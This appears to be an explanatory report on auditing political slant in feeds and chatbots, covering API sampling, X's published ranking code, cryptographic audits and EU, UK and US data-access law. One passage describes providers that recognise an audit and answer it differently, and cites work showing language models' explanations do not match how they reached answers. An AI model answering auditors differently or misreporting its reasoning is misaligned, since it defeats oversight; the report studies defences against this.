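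Missing videos create a false slant only if one side loses more of them than the other. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 videos in the 60 days before an election. The first party posts 600 of them in the last 20 days, and the second posts 400. If the API returns every video from the last 20 days but only 30% of the earlier ones, the auditor will find 720 videos from the first party and 580 from the second. The first party will seem to have published 55% of the videos, although its true share is 50%.

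Irrelevant results can distort the count too. Under the API's default ranking, only 17.2% of all results for the European election mentioned it. Others were about British immigration or the general election in India, so an auditor who labelled every video would partly measure the politics of other countries.

Rieder and colleagues recommend searching early, repeating each search and filtering the results by keyword. Ten searches in a row for one day's videos about ChatGPT found 773, compared with 456 from the first search alone. The researchers also suggest starting from a list of channels, because the API is more reliable for those. *Quotidian Web* (2026) argues for preserving random samples of YouTube, TikTok and other platforms. These would show what people post in general, but a sample would have to be enormous to include enough videos about one election.

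Other platforms besides YouTube have this problem. Earlier audits that Rieder and colleagues review found that Twitter's free 1% sample differed from the full stream in its mix of topics and places, especially during major events. TikTok's research API gave counts of views, likes and comments that did not match those in the app. An auditor who weights videos by views would carry that error into the result.

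### What answers alone can establish

Black-box tests can prove that a system has a fault, because the auditor can present the answers that show it. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), no finite number of queries can guarantee that a fault is absent unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) measures what an auditor still doesn't know. Each answer rules out every model that would have answered differently, and the auditor's uncertainty is the range of slants among the remaining models. Suppose only 1,000 questions matter and the auditor has asked 900, with half the answers leaning left. The true share of left-leaning answers is then between 45% and 55%, depending on the other 100. If the auditor has asked only 500, again with half leaning left, it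 is between 25% and 75%.

A random sample of questions gives a much narrower range, with a small risk of error. But the auditor first needs a list of the questions that matter, and nobody has one for a chatbot. The theory also assumes that a system always answers the same question in the same way, and chatbots don't.

Outsiders can learn little about the cause of a slant by querying a system. If a chatbot declines to discuss one candidate, the refusal could come from the model or from a filter around it, and an outsider cannot test the two separately. Asking the model why it refused does not solve this, since language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers, according to Casper and colleagues.

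*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. Their main strength is that they provide evidence from the actual system, but this depends on the provider treating the auditor's queries like anyone else's.

A provider that can recognise an audit could answer it differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta removed the scam adverts Japanese regulators were likely to find in its public advert library, instead of filtering out such adverts systematically.

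*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who gets every answer through a single audit interface cannot make up for the lack of an outside reference by sending more queries. The auditor might collect some answers as an ordinary user and compare them with those from the interface. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes using what the auditor already knows about the task to judge which answers are plausible.

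The number of reference answers matters. Suppose an auditor sends 400 queries and already knows the true answers to 20 of them, but the provider can't tell which. If m of the 400 answers are false, the probability of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − m/400)²⁰

The chance of catching at least one false answer is about 10% if the provider gives two and 88% if it gives 40. Godinot and colleagues therefore designed an audit in which a provider would need many false answers to change the result. The provider answers a large set of queries, and the auditor uses cryptography to retrieve only some of the answers without revealing which ones. This adds little computation and requires no change to the model. But a regulator would have to impose the audit, and the published proofs cover only yes-or-no decisions about two groups, which are much simpler than a feed or a chatbot's prose.

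### Publishing the ranking code

A company can also publish its ranking code, and X has gone further in doing so than any other large social network. Its early releases left out much of what decides a ranking. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* notes that the 2023 code lacked key parameters and the model's weights. Without the trained models, nobody could use the code to find out why a particular user had been shown a particular tweet, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*

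Bekavac and Mayer measured how much of the 2025 code an outsider can check. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines, sorting the components into four classes:

- In the first class, the code and all its settings are public, as with the formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100.
- In the second, the code is public but X can change the settings elsewhere. The factor of 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer does not follow is an example, because the live site may use another number.
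- In the third, only the request to another system is visible, as when the code asks for Grok's labels on a post.
- In the fourth, the code contains only a name, such as that of an internal table of "evergreen" posts.

Thirteen times, the code could not be traced further because it relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts fell mainly into the last two classes. In addition, 36 references to settings looked like missing pieces but belonged to 2023 code that the 2025 system no longer used.

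In January 2026 X published code for its Grok-based ranking model. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun, who called the release "redacted". X had withheld the weights for likes, replies and other reactions "for security reasons", and had not released the trained model or its training data. In May X added a pre-trained model and a program to run it.

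The August 2026 release addresses several of these criticisms. It includes the reaction weights, the filters and the model's configuration, in a codebase 10 to 15 times larger than before, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders can run parts of the code, including the ranker, so an auditor can now change one feature of an invented post and see whether its score rises. No test of the live feed can isolate the effect of one feature as cleanly. Users who post regularly can also download a file showing whether X has applied labels to their account or posts.

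Spammers can study the code X has published to get round its filters. Outsiders still can't reproduce a real person's feed, because they don't have the users' histories or the pool of posts that the live system works on. They also can't confirm from the code alone that X runs the version it published. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Elon Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check this. They would need access to X's servers and would have to repeat the check after each update.

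### Inspecting the system on the company's premises

Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, meaning full access to the model's internal workings, along with the training data, code and internal test results. Google argued to the EU in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs would always be a better check than reading source code. X's early code releases partly support this, because inspectors can learn little about a feed's politics from code without a trained model. Google's argument is much weaker when inspectors can also see the model and the data.

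An auditor who can only query a chatbot can only collect examples of how it treats conservatives and liberals. An auditor with access to the model's internals can record the numbers inside it during a conversation and train a classifier to predict the user's political side from them. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no information on which to base different treatment. This is stronger evidence than a set of balanced answers, although the classifier might be a poor one. Inspecting the training data requires less new science, because the auditor could count political documents in a closed corpus just as researchers do in open ones.

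Companies fear that inspectors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues propose that inspectors work in secure rooms on the company's premises, under confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors. Their precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A cheaper option is to have auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and have the company run those tests on the real system.

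Someone also has to settle disputes over access. Even data that seems harmless, such as certain combinations of weights and internal signals, might let an outsider reconstruct part of the model.

An inspection can establish what a system contains on the day of the visit. The public sees only the report and has to trust the inspectors, who have to trust that the company has shown them the live system. The inspectors could check this by comparing that system's output with same-day feeds donated by real users.

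### Proving which model produced a ranking

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust the company. The company would first publish a commitment, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model. With each ranking, it would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that the model with that fingerprint produced the ranking from the given inputs, without seeing the model.

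Godinot and colleagues review several schemes of this kind, including one that proves a simple model was trained fairly and another that certifies fairness on the data a system receives in use. They note that these schemes typically need the provider's cooperation and can require a lot of extra computation. The extra computation is a serious drawback for a feed that scores well over a thousand posts each time a user opens the app.

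Such proofs would expose silent changes, since a new model would need a new fingerprint. They would not show that the model is balanced, because a slanted model produces equally valid proofs. They also cover only the steps included in the calculation. If a filter removed one party's posts before the ranking began, the company could still prove that its model had correctly ranked the rest.

Alternatively, a secure chip can run the software in a sealed area and certify which program it ran. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company has to run its system on such chips.

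### Opening the training corpus

Nobody outside the company can draw a sample from a closed training corpus, and memorisation probes are no substitute for one.

Open corpora remove this obstacle for the models trained on them, but people can still miss problems in public data. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful and abusive material in widely used datasets after others had overlooked it. If the developer also publishes the filters and the text they removed, outsiders can find which step removed a group's pages.

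A developer that publishes its training corpus lets competitors copy the data and copyright holders search it for their own work. Outsiders still have to trust that the developer used the published corpus, since checking would mean training the model again. An open corpus is also only indirect evidence about commercial models, whose developers may have filtered the same web pages differently.

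## What researchers and regulators can demand by law

Researchers used to study social media with whatever data the companies chose to share, and the companies now share much less. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API in 2023. A year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following what spread on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence about platforms and the ways of getting it.

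The EU has gone furthest in giving researchers and regulators legal rights, so that they don't have to rely on companies' goodwill. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, puts special duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these duties. It can demand information, open an investigation, order changes and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

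### Risk assessments and yearly audits

A designated service first has to assess the "systemic risks" that its design, its algorithms or its users create. The Act groups them under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression, non-discrimination and consumer protection
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing, and gender-based violence.

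The company must then reduce these risks and pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. It must also explain its algorithms to regulators who ask.

Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, searched the risk assessments and audits that companies had published by the start of December. Four topics recurred in the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Political balance was not among them. Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub argued that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

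Scott and Jahangir point out that these documents show how the company performs against the risks in the Act, not whether its service keeps users safe. An auditor could object that a company had overlooked a risk to elections. But the Act does not specify how much more often a feed may recommend one party's videos than another's, so the auditor would have to invent a baseline.

The Act also requires large services to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling the user. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), in which the EU's privacy regulators interpret the rule, add that companies should present the options equally and stop profiling anyone who chooses the unprofiled one. Having both versions helps auditors, who can compare them as Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two feeds. However, the unprofiled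 version may not be neutral. For example, a list of a country's most popular videos involves no profiling, but it will lean towards whichever side makes the most popular videos.

### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two kinds of access. Paragraph 12 covers publicly visible data on the site, such as posts, which companies must supply in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the company. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), both academics and people at non-profit organisations qualify. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what they need to study a systemic risk.

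An auditor can use public data to measure what users post. The data usually do not show which users saw each post, so the auditor cannot use them to determine whether a feed treats two groups of users differently.

Companies have also been slow to comply. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that companies' application procedures varied widely, that some companies were slow to answer, and that they still disputed which data counted as public.

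The European Commission has acted against several platforms under the Digital Services Act over researchers' access to data. In June 2025 it accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, which included better access for researchers. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok did not give researchers adequate access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly over its checkmarks and its archive of adverts. This was the first fine under the Act, and X has appealed to the EU's General Court.

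The Commission published its preliminary findings against X in July 2024, 17 months before the fine. The decision would have been too late for a team that wanted X's data on the June 2024 European election soon after the campaign.

### One request for non-public data

Paragraph 4 of Article 40 covers data that only the company can see, such as records of what its feed showed to whom. The European Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, a detailed supplementary law, and opened an online portal for applications in October 2025. A request goes through these steps:

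1. The researchers apply through the portal to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. They can choose the coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the platform has its EU base.
2. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.
3. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get them. They may receive a copy, or they may have to work inside a secure system that the data never leave.
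4. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if sharing them would create a serious security risk or expose confidential information. It has to propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides within 15 days.

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were among the first to try to use the law to get platform data. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not reliably return, and for non-public material such as reports of rule-breaking posts and the internal guidelines for handling them.

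In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe applying to the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, so the Dutch assessment was only an opinion, and the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, made the decision under Irish law. It rejected the request on 19 February 2026, before TikTok had to do anything.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven requirements for applicants. The team failed five of them.

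| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| Belong to a research organisation | Failed |
| Be independent of commercial interests | Failed |
| Disclose the funding | Met |
| Protect the data and keep them confidential | Failed |
| Need the data and the period requested | Failed |
| Study a systemic risk in the EU | Met |
| Commit to publishing the results free of charge | Failed |

The first failure concerned proof of employment. All three worked full time at universities, but their proof was not in an official language of the Irish regulator. The other failures were mostly because they had explained too little, for example about what they could publish without revealing personal data. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had written the application as if for a research grant, but the regulator needed one that could survive a challenge in court. They now advise researchers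 to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officers from the start.

The two requirements they met matter for studies of slant. The Irish regulator seems to have accepted that hidden payment for political videos could be a systemic risk, so the subject itself did not stop them.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that national coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving. Weller said in mid-September that coordinators had still approved none of the applications. By around 10 September, the normal limit of 80 working days had passed for all 49. Coordinators may extend the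 limit, and Weller said they often go through several rounds of questions with applicants. In December 2026 the Irish regulator published a third version of its guidance.

Nobody managed to use this right in its first year, so it has not yet produced any evidence about bias. That may not mean the system has failed, because the early applicants had no guidance and most requests end up with a single regulator in a small country.

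### Knowing what to ask for

Applicants have to show that the data they want are "necessary" and "proportionate". *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) warns that a regulator that reads this rule narrowly will turn researchers down for being vague, because they have had so little access that they often cannot say exactly which data would answer their question.

To help researchers, the Act has platforms publish catalogues of the data they hold. Weller called the existing catalogues superficial. The catalogues do not have to be complete, and researchers may request unlisted data.

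Botero Arcila and colleagues argue that researchers need system-level data, which describe how a whole platform behaves over some period. A request for posts that contain certain keywords returns only what the researcher already thought of. An invented example shows how much a few system-level totals could reveal. Suppose a feed has to choose among posts from two parties during an election campaign:

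| | Times the feed could have shown a post | Times it did | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| Party B | 200,000 | 30,000 | 15% |

A researcher with simulated accounts sees only the posts the feed shows. Party A has 57% of those, so the feed seems to lean towards A. The first column shows that A had twice as many posts available as B, so the ranking actually favoured B. The cause could still be innocent, for example if users prefer B's posts, but a researcher with this column would at least be looking for the cause of a slant towards B rather than A.

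Platforms also constantly run experiments on their users to test new features. Weller said researchers had asked for the results of these tests during the consultation on the delegated act. If a platform had recorded how a change in ranking affected each party's reach, it would already have the results of a randomised experiment on millions of people.

*Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some platforms suggested a different arrangement, in which researchers would state their hypotheses and the platform would test them. This would protect users' data, but outsiders would have to trust the company's account of its own system. The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 makes it harder to trust such an account.

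### Whether the Act covers slant

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (6 November 2026), the European Commission objected to the feed's design because it creates "rabbit holes", recommending more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it. The Commission says this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. It faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its attempts to reduce it. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). TikTok can still contest the preliminary findings before the Commission decides.

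The case is about harmful repetition, not political lean. TikTok could satisfy the Commission by mixing more subjects into each feed and still show Democrats more than twice as many attacks on their own side as it shows Republicans. A feed could also be politically balanced and still keep showing a depressed teenager videos about sadness.

Most other enforcement has also concerned issues other than slant. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, identifies children's safety and addictive design as the year's themes. Two cases are more closely related to slant. The Commission began investigating TikTok over election risks in December 2024, after the Romanian vote. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommendation system, including the switch to a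 ranking model based on Grok.

The EU's Digital Services Act contains no test for political slant. It mentions "negative effects" on civic discourse and elections, so the Commission would have to argue that a slant was harmful, and unequal exposure alone does not show harm. The Commission would also need a baseline for measuring slant. Equal treatment of two parties' supporters is a workable baseline in the US, but most EU countries have five or more parties of very different sizes, and a feed that gave each party an equal share would greatly favour the smallest.

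The Commission may find it easier to act against a company for never measuring whether its feed has a political slant than to prove that it has one, because the Act requires companies to look for risks diligently. In its preliminary findings on TikTok, the Commission has already objected to a risk assessment, though over a different risk. A similar case about political slant could force platforms to measure their own slant and let an auditor see the method, but it would not settle how much slant is too much.

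### ChatGPT as a search engine

Lawmakers wrote the Act with social networks, shops and search engines in mind. Pierri and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models such as ChatGPT also met its criteria, because millions of people in the EU used them and they could influence elections. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Weller found the label odd, but ChatGPT does search the web, and the Act has no separate category for AI systems.

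The special duties begin four months after a company is notified of its designation, which for ChatGPT means around December 2026. OpenAI will then have to assess risks to elections, pay for yearly audits and answer requests from vetted researchers. Researchers could ask, for example, which pages ChatGPT retrieved for questions about an election and which of those it used. This would help them separate the effect of which pages ChatGPT retrieves from the effect of how it writes its answers, which is hard to do from outside the company.

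It is less certain that a request could cover the text OpenAI used to train its models. The Act covers the service, and OpenAI could argue that the training text is separate from the service and a trade secret. No coordinator has ruled on this.

### Summaries of training data

Article 53 of another EU law, the AI Act, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duty with fines in August 2026.

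Under the Commission's template for the summary, developers name the main public datasets they used, describe data from users and from other AI models, and give the total amount of text within very wide bands, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They also list the top 10% of websites their own crawlers collected, measured by amount of content, though small companies can list fewer.

An auditor could compare this list of websites with a list of news outlets whose political lean is known, as Ceron and colleagues did for open corpora. But the template does not require developers to say how much text came from each site. Ceron and colleagues' 94 outlets are all popular, so most large crawls would probably include all of them among their top sites. The auditor would then count 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets for every model trained on such a crawl, even if one developer had taken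 ten times as many pages from the right-leaning sites as another.

The summary also leaves out most of what happens after the crawl. Developers describe how they respected copyright holders' wishes and removed illegal content, but they need not publish their quality filters or say how often they repeated each source. Two models with identical summaries could therefore have learned from very different mixtures of data. The summary was designed mainly to help copyright holders find out whether a developer had used their work, and it suits that purpose much better than it suits a bias audit. An auditor could still use it to spot a gross omission, such as a crawl with no websites from a particular country.

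California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data include personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned or modified them. The part on cleaning goes somewhat beyond the EU template because it could include quality filters. But a developer can meet the requirement with a sentence or two, and a statement like "we removed low-quality pages" doesn't reveal whose pages were removed.

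Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn the law just before it took effect, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued, so developers have had to comply.

### Competition rules on ranking

Competition law provides a fairly clear baseline, which the Digital Services Act lacks. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids a "gatekeeper", such as Google or Amazon, from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, so an investigator knows which two groups to compare. Deciding which products are similar is the hard part, and researchers face the same problem when they try to measure self-preferencing from outside.

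The article also requires gatekeepers to apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. This requirement might cover a platform that favours the outside sellers who pay it the highest commission.

Regulators can get evidence that no academic could. Before the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, it obtained 5.2 terabytes of Google's search results, from about 1.7 billion queries. By comparison, the audit of Google and Bing before the 2024 US election recorded about 306,000 results. In the Commission's data, even the highest-ranked rival appeared on average only on page four. Such cases can take more than a decade. The Commission opened its investigation in 2010, and Google lost its last appeal in 2024.

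In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to impose rules on how Google behaves. In January 2026, it proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly and be able to demonstrate that it does. That requirement would shift the work of proof from outsiders to Google, which has the data.

These rules protect businesses and their customers. A search engine that ranked left-leaning newspapers above equally relevant right-leaning ones would not be favouring its own product, so the ban on self-preferencing would not apply. The right-leaning newspapers might complain of discriminatory conditions, but they would first need evidence that the ranking was biased.

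### British rules on access to data

The Online Safety Act lets British regulators demand information from platforms. In February 2026 Ofcom, the communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to supply detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content. X called this "the most burdensome" request it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, 2026). All three companies challenged the order in court, and the High Court ruled against them in October (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026).

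The ruling matters beyond moderation because studies of slant lack figures such as how many users saw something. But Ofcom asked about harmful content, and most political videos are lawful and individually harmless.

Researchers in Britain do not yet have a right like the one in Article 40. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government create one for research into online safety. In September 2026 an expert taskforce recommended three ways to improve access, which Gardener (2026), in *Final report*, summarises:

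- Clearer legal guidance for researchers who scrape public web pages. Boutopoulou, the lead author of the taskforce's report, writes that it also considers a "safe harbour", a law that would protect them from being sued.
- Standard procedures for data donation.
- A new independent body with legal powers, which would approve researchers and give them secure access to data that the platforms hold.

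For studies of slant, the third option, an independent body, would add the most, because neither scraping nor data donation can reveal the posts that a feed could have shown but did not. It would also take the longest, since the government would have to decide how to fund and run it. The body would have its own secure systems and standard contracts, which could spare researchers some of the difficulties Goanta and Iamnitchi faced. In the meantime, British researchers can apply for data under the EU's law. The Weizenbaum Institute notes that applicants can be based anywhere as long as they study risks in the EU.

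### American demands for "unbiased" AI

The US has no equivalent of Article 40. Senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would give researchers access to platform data, but Congress has not passed it.

The federal government has instead used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

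The order is the only measure described here that directly addresses political slant in AI, but it would be difficult to enforce as a test because it depends on intent, which most detection methods cannot establish. A model that leans left because of its training corpus could comply, while one whose developer had deliberately corrected that lean might not. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and a government with other views could replace that example and keep the rest of the wording.

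In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a model's description and acceptable-use policy, and for a way for users to report biased answers. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A seller can therefore meet most of the requirements without letting anyone count documents in its training data or run a large test of its answers.

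### Objections to forced disclosure

Privacy is the most common objection to giving researchers data. A scandal broke in 2018 over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of data on millions of Facebook users, which an academic had collected with a quiz app. Platforms told the Commission that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data. Weller answered that the same platforms regularly sell data. The platforms' position is inconsistent, but the data is still sensitive, and a record of which political videos someone watched is especially so.

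The objection is strongest when the data describe individuals. The two-party example above needs only four totals, which identify nobody. Studies of how a feed treats different kinds of user need more detail, and the Act lets coordinators require a secure system for them. With such a system, other scientists cannot easily check the results. Goanta and Iamnitchi think research on the most sensitive data may need new forms of peer review.

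Platforms also want to protect trade secrets, because a rival could copy a ranking formula and spammers could exploit it. Under the Act, a company's commercial interests can change how researchers get access but should not be a reason to refuse it altogether. Coordinators had not applied this rule by September, because no request had yet reached a platform. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, Matheson, a law firm that advises technology companies, has already briefed clients on what to expect. Researchers will seldom have comparable help. Pierri and colleagues describe university legal teams as small and fragmented, and say that some platforms alluded to possible legal action against researchers and NGOs.

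The most serious worry is that regulators will use a test for slant to police opinions. The worry is reasonable, because whoever sets the baseline decides which side counts as over-represented, and a government has an obvious interest in the answer. If a ruling party could fine a platform for showing too many attacks on its politicians, it could use a finding like the one about TikTok in 2024 to suppress criticism. Critics in the US already call the Digital Services Act censorship. Pierri and colleagues regard that charge as a self-serving story that platform owners help to spread, and most of the Act's duties do concern procedures.

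The American order raises the same problem from the other political direction, because a company that wants government contracts has a reason to avoid answers the current administration would call ideological.

A law could limit this danger by requiring platforms to disclose what their feeds show without punishing them for the results. Platforms would have to publish how often their feeds could have shown each party's posts and how often they did, and let vetted researchers check the figures, but the law wouldn't set any permitted level. Voters, advertisers and journalists could then judge the figures against whichever baseline they preferred. Someone would still have to decide which posts belong to which party, and a platform under political pressure might adjust its feed as soon as the figures came out.
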